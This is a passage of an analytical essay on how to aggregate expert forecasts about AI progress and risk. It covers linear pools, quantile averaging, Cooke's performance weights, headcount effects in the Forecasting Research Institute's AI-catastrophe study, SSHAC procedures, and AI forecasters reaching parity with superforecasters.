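The mean is now 2039. The eight original members are 4 years from it and the two newcomers are 16 years from it, so the variance of the members' means is

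(8 × 4² + 2 × 16²) / 10 = 64

Adding the members' own variance of 25 gives 89, so the standard deviation of the pooled distribution is about 9.4 years. It has nearly doubled, although no panel member has become less certain.

The organiser can also combine the forecasts by averaging the members' 10th percentiles, then their 50th percentiles, and so on, instead of averaging the probabilities for each year. Statisticians call this quantile averaging. Lichtendahl and colleagues showed in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) that both methods give the same mean but quantile averaging gives a lower variance.

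| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight original members | 2029 | 2035 | 2041 | 5 years |
| All ten, pooled distribution | 2029 | 2037 | 2055 | 9.4 years |
| All ten, quantile average | 2033 | 2039 | 2045 | 5 years |

Almost all the extra width in the pooled distribution is on the late side, because the 90th percentile moves 14 years later while the 10th hardly moves. The distribution also has two humps, with little probability around 2047, so a reader who sees only "2039, give or take 9 years" will picture the wrong shape.

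The quantile average has one peak and is no wider than a single member's forecast. Cooke (2022) points out in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that its width does not depend on how far apart the members' forecasts are. If the newcomers expected the milestone in 2155, the quantile average would be centered on 2059 with a standard deviation of 5 years, which is a confident forecast of a year that every member considers very unlikely.

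### Why averaging honest forecasts exaggerates uncertainty

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that if panel members' probability forecasts are each perfectly calibrated but differ from one another, the pooled distribution formed by averaging them is never calibrated.

For example, the British forecaster and the economist might each see a different clue about whether a milestone will happen this year. Without any clues, the chance is 50%. Each clue points the right way 80% of the time, and the clues' errors are independent. Each forecaster says 80% if their clue points to "yes" and 20% if it points to "no", so both are calibrated.

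When both forecasters say 80%, their average is also 80%. But each clue favours "yes" by 4 to 1, so together they favour it by 16 to 1, and the milestone happens in 94% of such cases. The average is too low because it doesn't account for their different evidence. If they had seen the same clue, 80% would have been right.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, proved a similar result for whole distributions. Their proof uses the percentile at which the true outcome falls in each member's distribution. Over many questions, a calibrated member's percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. The outcome's percentile in the pooled distribution is the average of the members' percentiles, so an outcome at one member's 90th percentile and another's 50th falls at the 70th percentile of their pool. These averages bunch towards the middle unless the members' percentiles always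 match. Outcomes therefore fall near the centre of the pooled distribution too often, so that distribution is too wide.

Quantile averaging reduces this excess spread but doesn't always remove it. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives an example with three equally good forecasters. The average variance is about 4.2 for the pooled distribution and 3.5 for the quantile average, but the squared error of the combined central forecast is only about 2.8.

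Statisticians can also correct pooled forecasts that are too cautious. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes one method, which moves pooled probabilities above 50% further up and those below 50% further down. In the example with the clues, it would have to raise 80% to 94%. The organiser has to estimate the size of the adjustment from past forecasts and their outcomes, as *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) notes for a weather version of the method. Weather services have thousands of past forecasts with known outcomes, but a new AI panel has few, and none for forecasts of 2050.

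Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that pooling may not be the most accurate way to combine LEAP's forecasts. They use it to show the full variation in experts' beliefs, and the extra width is not an error for that purpose.

### What the wider forecast gains and loses

The proofs apply only if members are calibrated, and the eight and the newcomers can't both be calibrated if they often disagree this much. Whatever year the milestone arrives, at least one group will be off by at least 10 years, or twice its stated standard deviation. A calibrated member with bell-shaped forecasts would miss that badly only about one time in 20. If such gaps appear on question after question, the organiser can tell before any outcome is known that somebody is overconfident, but not who.

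The logarithmic score, a scoring rule for distributions, is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast assigned to what happened (strictly, the probability density, which here is roughly the probability per year). Scores closer to zero are better. The eight original members assigned 2036 a probability of about 7.8%, so if the milestone arrives then, their score will be ln(0.078), or −2.55.

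| Year of milestone | Eight original members | All ten, pooled | All ten, quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | −2.55 | −2.77 | −2.71 |
| 2045 | −4.53 | −4.53 | −3.25 |
| 2055 | −10.53 | −4.14 | −7.65 |

Adding the newcomers to the pool costs 0.22 if the milestone arrives in 2036 and gains 6.4 if it arrives in 2055. If these were the only possible years and 2055 had probability p, the newcomers would improve the expected score when

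p × 6.39 > (1 − p) × 0.22

which is true if p is above about 3.4%. The newcomers don't have to be probably right to be worth including.

Adding the newcomers can never lower the pool's score by more than 0.22 on any question, because the original members still supply 80% of the probability. The possible gain is much larger because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes a forecast that gave almost no chance to what happened. The result doesn't depend entirely on that penalty. Judged by the squared error of the mean, the newcomers would be worth including if the chance of 2055 were above about 5.3%.

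The quantile average does best if the truth lies between the two camps' forecasts. It easily beats the pool if the answer is 2045, a year neither camp thought likely, but does much worse than the pool if the newcomers are right.

### Correcting overconfidence or adding noise

A wider spread can be useful even if the newcomers' central forecast is wrong. Suppose that outcomes on questions like this one centre on the original members' date. If the original members typically miss by 5 years, as they claim, adding the newcomers worsens the pool's expected logarithmic score by about 0.2. If they typically miss by 10 years, adding the newcomers improves it by about 0.3, because the newcomers put probability on late years, where some of the original members' worst misses fall.

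But adding members is a clumsy way to fix overconfidence, because the original members could gain about 0.8 by stating a standard deviation of 10 years themselves. An organiser who wants only a wider range should probably start by showing members how often their past ranges contained the truth.

Cooke examined expert overconfidence in 49 studies, in which 530 experts gave ranges for quantities in their own fields, including some whose true values the researchers knew or later learned. Only 26% of the experts passed a statistical test comparing how often the true values fell inside their ranges with how often they should have. When he tested combined forecasts, equal-weight pools failed in 2 of the 49 studies and quantile averages failed in 28. The pools' extra width was generally an advantage because most of the experts were poorly calibrated.

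Economic data support the opposite conclusion. Lichtendahl and colleagues used growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of economists, and found that the quantile average outperformed the pool whether the pool was overconfident or underconfident.

Part of the conflict comes from how the researchers measured success. Cooke's test checks whether the true answers fall within the ranges as often as they should, but doesn't reward narrow ranges. Pools and quantile averages did almost equally well on a combined score that also rewards narrowness, averaging 0.15 and 0.14. Both did far worse than Cooke's preferred method, which gives more weight to experts who did well on the questions with known answers and averaged 0.55 on the same data.

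The forecasters' experience probably matters too. Economists find out every quarter how wrong their forecasts were. Members of an AI panel get similar feedback on questions about next year's benchmarks, but they have had no chance to find out whether their ranges for 2040 are too narrow. Pooling therefore seems safer for distant questions.

Researchers also disagree about whether diversity suits single-number forecasts or whole distributions. *Too many expert opinions in the bunch*, an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, advises that diverse opinions can help the average of people's central forecasts but may hurt the probabilities. The abstract of Cooke (2026), *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, reports that diversity makes averaged single-number forecasts worse but helps when experts give distributions.

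The Darden article and Cooke (2025) can both be right about different data. The Darden article is about pools that become too cautious as their members' views diverge. The experts in Cooke's data were often too confident, and some of their central forecasts were very far off. Cooke's *Wisdom or Madness* cites earlier research on 49 panels, in which averaging the experts' central forecasts gave a mean error of about 1,472 times the true value, while taking the median of the pooled distribution gave a mean error of 3.8 times the true value. A few enormous misses can dominate figures like these. Forecasts of a milestone's date can't be wrong by such large factors, but forecasts of computing power or revenue might be.

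Cooke also found that, in 40 of the larger panels, agreement among experts did not predict how well the panel would perform. Experts who agreed with the others about what was possible tended to be more accurate in panels whose ranges were accurate on the whole, and less accurate in panels whose ranges were not. An organiser who doesn't yet know whether her panel's ranges are accurate therefore can't treat a narrow spread as a good sign.

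Some methods narrow the pool by reducing the influence of unusual forecasts. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* suggests removing the lowest and highest forecasts when a pool is too wide, and the middle ones when its members are too confident and too alike. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes taking the median of members' probabilities at each value, which gives better calibration than the mean if the experts are independent and well calibrated. On the panel of ten, removing the two earliest and two latest forecasts would leave six people who expect the milestone in 2035. The median method would have the same effect, since eight members give the milestone an 84% chance by 2040 and two give it almost none. Both methods would discard the forecasts of the two people the organiser recruited for their different outlook.

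### How headcount sets the headline

When a panel splits into camps, the combined forecast depends heavily on how many members each camp has. A clear example is the Forecasting Research Institute's 22-person study of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which the institute defined as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse.

The institute recruited 11 people for each camp. The worried experts came through referrals from the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and from the effective altruism community. So the even split came from the study's design and isn't evidence of how common each view is.

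Over eight weeks in 2023, participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median forecast moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants whose forecasts changed gave reasons other than the debate, such as policymakers' greater attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

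A wide spread can remain after a long and serious discussion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics started from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100.

For a simple calculation, give every member the final median of his or her camp. The mean of 11 forecasts of 20% and 11 of 0.12% is about 10%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. They convert each probability p to odds of p / (1 − p), multiply the odds together, take the 22nd root and convert the answer back to a probability. Here that gives

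√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173, or about 1.7%

Changing the number of seats changes all of these headlines.

| Worried members | Sceptics | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 5.5% | 0.5% | 0.12% |
| 10 | 12 | 9.2% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| 11 | 11 | 10.1% | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| 12 | 10 | 11.0% | 2.2% | 20% |
| 16 | 6 | 14.6% | 5.5% | 20% |

The median falls within the larger camp. Replacing two sceptics with two worried members could move it from 0.12% to 20% without anyone learning anything about AI. The mean changes more smoothly, but it hardly depends on how low the sceptics' forecasts are. If all 11 sceptics raised their forecasts from 0.12% to 1%, the mean would rise only from 10.1% to 10.5%, while the geometric mean of odds would nearly triple, to 4.8%.

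An organiser who seeks a diversity of worldviews will therefore find it very hard to avoid influencing the answer. She could match each camp's seats to how common its view is among experts, but she would first have to decide who counts as an expert. Including superforecasters would make the panel more sceptical, and including people who work on AI risk would make it more worried. Giving each camp the same number of seats would also be a choice that affects the answer.

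### How readers react to ranges and disagreement

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports that numerical ranges did little harm to trust, which is relevant if organisers fear that publishing a wide range will make people trust them less. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, participants read facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Trust in the numbers and their source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

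Those were facts about the present, which people may expect experts to know. For forecasts, giving a range can even increase trust. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Howe, MacInnis and colleagues showed a national sample of Americans predictions of sea-level rise. Giving both the best and the worst case raised trust in the scientists, but giving only the worst case did not. The gain disappeared when the text added that storm surges made the full effects unpredictable. An honest AI panel that publishes a range should also admit that it may have missed something important, but this might cancel any trust the range had gained.

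Readers seem to find disagreement between experts harder to accept than quantified uncertainty, such as error ranges. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that quantified uncertainty usually had positive effects or none, while disagreement among scientists tended to have negative ones.

Professionals also distinguish between experts who agree on a range and experts who conflict. In *Is imprecise knowledge better than conflicting expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked American insurers to price cover against disasters. In some cases, groups of experts agreed on a range of probabilities, and in others each group gave a different precise figure. The insurers charged more for flood and hurricane cover when the experts conflicted, but less for cover against house fires. The experiment measured prices, not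 trust, and the mixed result makes it hard to predict what officials would do with an AI forecast.

Adding a member to make a panel more legitimate can therefore also reduce readers' trust in it. The economist's name on the member list may make readers trust the panel more, but her forecast of 20% next to her colleagues' 65% may make them trust it less. Most of the experiments on membership presented bodies that gave one decision or one set of numbers, so they could not detect a loss of trust caused by visible disagreement. Subtracting one study's result from another's would not give the net effect, because the studies used different audiences and asked different questions.

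Presentation could make a large difference to how readers see the spread. The organiser of the ten-member panel could truthfully publish a single range of 2029 to 2055 or announce that eight members expect 2035 and two expect 2055. The range looks like ordinary uncertainty, which readers seem to tolerate, while the announcement looks like a dispute. An organiser who cares only about perceived legitimacy would be tempted to publish the range alone. This would hide the disagreement, though less thoroughly than the UN panel's consensus text might.

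Some loss of trust is also appropriate, because a reader who learns that the members' forecasts are 20 years apart should have less confidence in any single date. But the reader would be wrong to conclude that the panel is incompetent or dishonest, since a panel that reports its disagreements accurately describes what its members think. Surveys that ask only how much people trust "the panel" may not distinguish lower confidence in a date from distrust of the panel itself.

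### Whether a wide range is any use to a policymaker

A minister may complain that she cannot plan around a panel's range of 7% to 35% for AI's share of work hours. A wide range is also easy to exploit, because a company that opposes regulation can quote the panel's low end while a campaign group quotes the high end.

Whether the complaint is fair depends on the decision. On the panel of ten, the newcomers lower the forecast chance of reaching the milestone by 2040 from 84% to 67%. A government that would prepare for it if the chance were above 50% should still prepare. But the newcomers also raise the chance that it arrives after 2050 from about 0.1% to 17%, which matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to train people for jobs that AI would take over at the milestone. Training that takes until 2050 to pay for itself would almost certainly be wasted under the original forecast,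 while under the wider one it is still unlikely to pay for itself but might be worth some money.

The complaint is stronger when the range includes the probability at which the decision changes. Suppose a safety measure is worth funding only if the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 5%. The worried group in the 22-person study would fund it and the sceptics wouldn't. With a single headline number, the minister would have an answer, but it would depend on how the organiser had combined the forecasts. The same forecasts have a mean of 10%, which would justify funding the measure, and a geometric mean of 1.7%, which wouldn't.

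Waiting might not help her much. The best question the participants found was whether METR or a similar group will report by 2030 that AI systems have dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Members whose forecasts differ widely may still agree on what to do. Several sceptics thought their own low estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. If enough of the panel agrees, the minister can act without knowing which camp has the better forecast.

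## What can an organiser do when accuracy and legitimacy pull apart?

If an organiser wants the economist from Nairobi on the panel but fears that her forecasts will make it less accurate, he can give her a seat without giving her forecasts equal weight in the aggregate. Members can speak, propose questions and publish their reasons on equal terms even if the aggregation formula gives their forecasts different weights.

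### The best weight for newcomers

Suppose ten labour economists from countries the panel has ignored join its ten original members. V is still 64, the mean squared error of the original members' average. S is now the mean squared error of the newcomers' average, and C is the average product of the two groups' errors. Suppose S is 400 and the groups' errors are independent, so C is 0.

If the newcomers' average gets weight w and the original members' average gets the rest, the combined forecast has a mean squared error of

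(1 − w)²V + 2w(1 − w)C + w²S

If all 20 people count equally, each group gets half the weight and the error is 0.25 × 64 + 0.25 × 400 = 116, nearly double what it was before the newcomers joined.

To find the best weight, set C to 0, differentiate with respect to w and look for the point where the slope is zero:

−2(1 − w)V + 2wS = 0

w = V / (V + S) = 64 / 464 ≈ 14%

| Weight on newcomers | Mean squared error |
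|---|---|
| 0% | 64 |
| 14% | 55 |
| 25% | 61 |
| 28% | 64 |
| 50% | 116 |

So the same ten newcomers can nearly double the panel's error or cut it by a seventh, depending on how much weight their forecasts get. The error matches the original panel's when they get about 28% of the total weight, which is twice the best share. An organiser who cares about legitimacy could give them a quarter of the weight and still publish better forecasts than the original panel did.

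When the groups share some error, the best weight on the newcomers is (V − C) / (V + S − 2C). If C is 60, this weight falls to about 1%. If C is greater than V, which here means a correlation above 0.4, the best weight is negative. The organiser should then move the aggregate away from the newcomers' forecast, which would be hard to explain to them.

Even a 14% weight may be hard to explain. A newcomer who learns of it may feel that the panel wanted her name more than her opinion, and a newspaper could report that the panel values a forecast from London six times as highly as one from Nairobi. The organiser could reply that the weights reflect past errors if the economist had scored forecasts, but she has none, so S would be a guess about how wrong people like her tend to be.

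A bad guess also reduces accuracy. If S is really 100, the best weight is 39%, and an organiser who uses 14% gets an error of about 50, compared with 41 from weighting the groups equally. Economists who combine forecasts have found for decades that weights estimated from past errors often do no better than a simple average.

### Testing members on questions with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that replaces the guess with a test. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each of a set of questions from the field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. In a study of food poisoning, one question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200). *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes how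 organisers have used the method for nuclear safety, ice sheets and the long eruption on the island of Montserrat.

An expert gets two scores. Statistical accuracy depends on where the true answers fall in her ranges. Over 20 questions, a calibrated expert should see about one answer below her 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above. If s is the share of answers that fell in each of the four ranges and p is the share that should have, the score starts from

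2 × 20 × the sum of s × ln(s / p)

Comparing this with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom gives the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by luck.

| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful expert | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Overconfident expert | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

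The second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. Halving the width of the ranges only about doubles informativeness, so the overconfident expert in the table can't make up for low statistical accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

This method could suit the economist. If she typically misses by 20 points and gives ranges wide enough to reflect that, she will outscore a colleague who misses by 8 points but claims to be within 3. Cooke wrote in the magazine Resources that good expert forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status, so someone LEAP would never find through its citation lists could still do well. But the method scores each expert alone, so she gets no credit for erring in the opposite direction from her colleagues,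 even though that was the best accuracy argument for appointing her.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Cooke and colleagues compared performance weights with equal weights in the 49 studies mentioned earlier, which contained 580 test questions. They set the performance weights using 80% of each study's questions, scored both combinations on the rest, and repeated this for different splits. Performance weights did better in 42 of the 49 studies. The researchers also shuffled the answers at random among each panel's members and found that luck alone could not produce such large differences between experts, so the differences in skill seem real.

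Their headline figure, a 65% improvement in single-number forecasts from performance weighting, means that averaging the experts' best guesses typically produces errors 65% larger than those of the performance-weighted combination. Those errors are also 46% larger than the errors from an equal-weight combination of the experts' full distributions. Equal weighting of full distributions therefore produces errors only about 13% larger than performance weighting does (1.65 / 1.46 = 1.13). Most of the improvement comes from asking experts for ranges and pooling them, which an organiser can do without ranking anyone.

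Critics have questioned the evidence for performance weights for years. The weights came out ahead in 44 of 45 cases in early tests, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that those tests judged the method by its own scoring formula, Cooke's, on the same questions that had set the weights. The newer comparison uses fresh questions but the same formula.

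Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the method gives experts a reason to answer honestly and whether it works on new questions. He left out one test question at a time and found performance weights ahead in only 9 of 14 studies. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, argued that this procedure is unfair, because leaving out a question raises the weight of experts who did badly on it just before the method has to predict its answer. He split the questions of 13 studies into halves instead, and performance weights won 20 of 26 comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would turn up about once in 200 attempts. (Cooke gives odds of roughly one in 800, which is the figure for 21 wins or more.)

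Another worry is that a test may be too short. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), the psychologists Bolger and Rowe consider ten questions too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. An expert answering six questions a month would need more than 20 years to make that many.

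Performance weighting also comes in a harsh version and a mild one. In the harsh version, the organiser chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast its best score. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated eight experts who answered 20 related test questions, and the harsh version gave almost all the weight to one or two of them. On new questions, it did little or no better than equal weights. The mild version, which has no optimised cut-off, reduced the error by 13% to 19%.

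The simulation's test questions were correlated, as questions about AI progress are, so it may be a good guide to how the method would work on an AI panel. If so, the choice between the versions is easy. With the harsh version, the organiser would recruit eight people from eight countries, publish what is essentially one person's forecast, and gain almost nothing. Cooke says some practitioners already set the cut-off low enough for every expert to count. He thinks this is inconsistent with the theory but says it has worked well.

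The test is most useful when the organiser knows little about the new members. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models and found that equal averaging was competitive when every model was strong but fragile when some were unreliable.

The results of a test would still depend on who chose the questions. Questions about American AI companies would favour the British forecaster, and questions about African labour markets would favour the economist. No test resembles the task of forecasting the state of AI in 2050, either.

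### How American earthquake studies handle unusual experts

Engineers who assess nuclear plants face a similar problem when they estimate the probability of earthquakes so rare that nobody can score the forecasts. In the late 1980s, two large American studies gave very different average hazards for the same sites. In the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study, a single expert's unusual model of ground motion accounted for much of the average at many sites. Federal agencies and the electricity industry then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published rules for such studies in 1997.

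The rules separate people who argue for a view from people who weigh it. A proponent defends a particular model. Evaluators have to consider every serious model, including those they dislike, and decide how much weight each deserves. They aim for a distribution that captures the centre, body and range of technically defensible interpretations, and they don't have to reach a consensus. A peer-review panel follows the work and checks that the evaluators haven't ignored anything. The 1997 rules referred to the views of the "informed technical community", but later guidance changed the wording, partly because it sounded like an opinion poll.

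Under these rules, the economist could appear as a proponent, and her influence would depend on her argument, not on how many people agreed with her. That would largely solve the headcount problem in the 22-person study of AI catastrophe. But it would shift power to the evaluators, whose weights are judgements that haven't been tested against outcomes. Cooke's method at least checks whether experts' probabilities have matched reality before.

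SSHAC was designed for regulators, who must defend their decisions in hearings, and it probably works well for them. It offers much less to people who want representation, because specialists decide what counts as technically defensible. The largest studies also take years and cost millions of dollars, so a panel that surveys its members every month could adopt SSHAC's division of roles but not the whole procedure.

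### Four changes to what a panel publishes

Organisers can also reduce the conflict by relying less on a single headline number, for example by publishing each group's forecast separately, as LEAP does. The effect on accuracy depends on which forecasts readers use. In the example with ten newcomers, readers who combine the two forecasts get an error of 55, compared with 64 if they use only the original members' forecast and 400 if they use only the newcomers'. Separate publication should help acceptance because each group's view stays visible, but it also lets readers pick the forecast they hoped to see.

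The choice of groups also affects how much disagreement readers see. LEAP's professions mostly agree with one another, so reporting by profession hides most of the disagreement on the panel. Reporting by country might reveal more, but it would treat each member as a delegate of their country. Grouping members by how they reason about AI would probably tell readers the most, but journalists would like it least because labels such as "people who extrapolate trends" are clumsy in headlines. An organiser who reports by group should still publish a combined figure and its weights, because otherwise reporters will calculate their own.

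An organiser can also let a representative body choose the questions and have a panel with good forecasting scores answer them. Good Judgment says it collects topics from decision makers because forecasts otherwise risk becoming "a parlor game". For an AI panel, that body could include labour ministries, trade unions and a call-centre worker in Manila, none of whom would need to be good at assigning probabilities.

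This doesn't reduce accuracy on any given question, because the same forecasters answer it. The panel's average score may still get worse, since informal work in Kenya is harder to forecast than the price of a computer chip. This is another reason to score a trend line alongside the panel and judge the panel by how much it beats the trend line, not by its average score.

The body would also need help drafting questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that when the company asked AI systems to write questions, the systems presupposed data that didn't exist and missed the political context that makes a question useful. Inexperienced people could also presuppose data that doesn't exist. But an editor who changes "jobs" to "registered jobs" because only registered jobs have statistics removes the workers whom the body was meant to bring in. Some members may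 also resent an arrangement in which people from poorer countries ask the questions and people from rich ones answer them. The arrangement meets the strongest part of the fairness argument, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks that affected people should supply the probabilities as well.

Third, the panel could publish minority forecasts with reasons, much as courts publish dissenting judgments. The economist's forecast could have a weight of 14% in the aggregate and still get a full page in the report. This doesn't change the aggregate, and a government with a low threshold for action may find the dissent more useful. The drawback is lower acceptance, because readers seem to lose trust when they see experts disagree.

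Dissents also need rules. If the organiser chooses which ones to print, critics will suspect favouritism, so it would be better to let any member publish one when her forecast falls outside, say, the middle 80% of the panel's forecasts. The panel should then score dissents like any other forecast. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, remarks that experts and language models are both good at plausible self-justification, so readers should be able to look up the record of a member who writes well but predicts disaster every year.

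Finally, the organiser can fix a rule in advance for changing the weights as questions resolve. Here is a simple one, where n is the number of resolved questions:

new weight = (50 × starting weight + n × weight that the results suggest) / (50 + n)

The starting weight counts as much as the results of 50 questions, so a few lucky or unlucky results can't change it much. Suppose V is 64 and S is 400, as before, and the results correctly suggest a weight of 14%.

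| Resolved questions | Newcomers' weight if they start at half | Error | Newcomers' weight if they start at a quarter | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 116 | 25% | 61 |
| 25 | 38% | 82 | 21% | 58 |
| 150 | 23% | 59 | 17% | 56 |
| 450 | 17% | 56 | 15% | 55 |

Starting at half reduces accuracy substantially for the first few dozen questions, but only slightly after that. It also treats newcomers as equals until there is evidence that they aren't, which is easier to defend to them than a guess that they are worse. Because the organiser publishes the rule before seeing anybody's forecasts, he can't adjust the weights to get the answer he wants. The original members can also lose influence under the same formula.

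The rule works badly if questions resolve together. A single jump in AI capabilities could settle 20 benchmark questions in a month, and the formula would count them as 20 separate pieces of evidence. The organiser could instead count each cluster of related questions as one. Applying the weights to long-range outcomes would also mean assuming that skill at next year's questions carries over to them.

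### If AI systems match the best human forecasters

So far, panels have given all their seats to people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that AI had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, which calls that practice into question. Half of the test's questions are generated from data series such as share prices, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

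The test uses an index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100, on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50. In October, Harford put superforecasters at 68.9, the best specialised AI systems at 68.8, ordinary people at 62.8 and language models with no special tuning at just over 61.

"Parity" here means that the institute found no statistically significant difference. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. The test could have missed a real difference, and the institute did not rule this out. It said that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that its comparison with human forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. It has promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

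Good Judgment objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas its own teams discuss questions and keep revising. It says that about eight people answered each question, half as many as it uses for even its most basic commissions. It also complains that the test doesn't account for copying. The market questions include a recent market price, and forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

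Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, followed up the copying problem in *The Copier Line*. Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by repeating the price given in the question, and compared 527 entries with that score. 442 entries did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after correcting for the 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by copying the price.

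The superforecasters saw the prices too, so the AI systems' access to them doesn't make the comparison unfair. But parity on these questions means that the best AI system and the best humans each seem to add about the same small amount to a price that many other people had already worked out. If those people stopped forecasting, the AI systems might do much worse.

Other test results are consistent with the institute's announcement. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters from the website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the lead was 0.26 points and no longer statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. That summer, an AI won the public Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence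 now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times). The best systems now seem about as good as the best people at short-range questions of the usual kinds.

Forecasting AI progress may differ from forecasting traditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that machines match top humans on traditional questions, but says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI every year. They gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026, and OpenAI claimed to have solved one that September. It adds that nobody has yet shown how well AI systems forecast decades ahead, or how well they forecast the effects of a particular policy, which are often what a minister wants to know.

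### What is left for people to do

We can use the formula for weights to decide whether people should keep their seats on grounds of accuracy. Treat an AI system as the existing panel, with V at 64, and suppose a human forecaster is equally accurate. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, then C is 51, and averaging the two forecasts reduces the error to about 58. A person can be much less accurate than the machine and still help, as the newcomers with an error of 400 did, if her errors are different enough from the machine's. But a human with an error of 100, whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the machine's, should get no weight.

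So parity most threatens people who forecast the way AI systems do. The British forecaster reads the news, looks up how often similar events have happened and adjusts. An AI system does the same thing faster. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He also says top forecasters already use AI, which will tend to make their errors more like those of AI systems. The economist's chances depend on whether she knows things that no AI system can read, perhaps from interviews with employers in Nairobi, and on whether she makes her forecast before asking a chatbot.

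Diversity can matter for accuracy even on a panel made up only of bots. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses, reports that successful bot makers usually combine several forecasts, and that one added the model Grok because its errors differed from those of the other models. Selection also matters, since Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, while a team of the best ten nearly matched them.

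Forecasting software affects the arguments from legitimacy unevenly. The argument from trust now depends on whether officials would use a software forecast as readily as a human panel's. They might, and then human seats would add no trust. The argument that agreement among forecasters is evidence for outsiders gets weaker where the software has a long record, but it also applies to the software. Many forecasting products are built on the same few language models, so agreement among five of them may be little better evidence than one forecast. Two of the systems the institute named come from xAI and Google DeepMind, whose parent companies have a large financial interest in what governments expect AI to do. A panel of such systems would have the same conflict of interest that made people distrust a science board full of industry employees, and the conflict would be harder to see.

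The fairness argument hardly changes, because it doesn't depend on affected people forecasting better than anyone else. Karger's advice at the Harvard Kennedy School session, to start from policymakers' questions, was a response to the progress of AI. Both give more support to the body that sets questions than to seats for human forecasters.

However good AI forecasts become, there is still one reason to keep people as forecasters on the panel, which is that they benefit from doing the forecasting. Harford compares using an AI forecast to having a language model write one's essay, because the result may be excellent but the person who asked for it has missed out on the thinking. He cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. If the seats are meant to benefit the people who fill them,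 the officials who will have to act on the forecasts have the best claim to one, ahead of the British forecaster and the economist, because they would learn something from being wrong in public.
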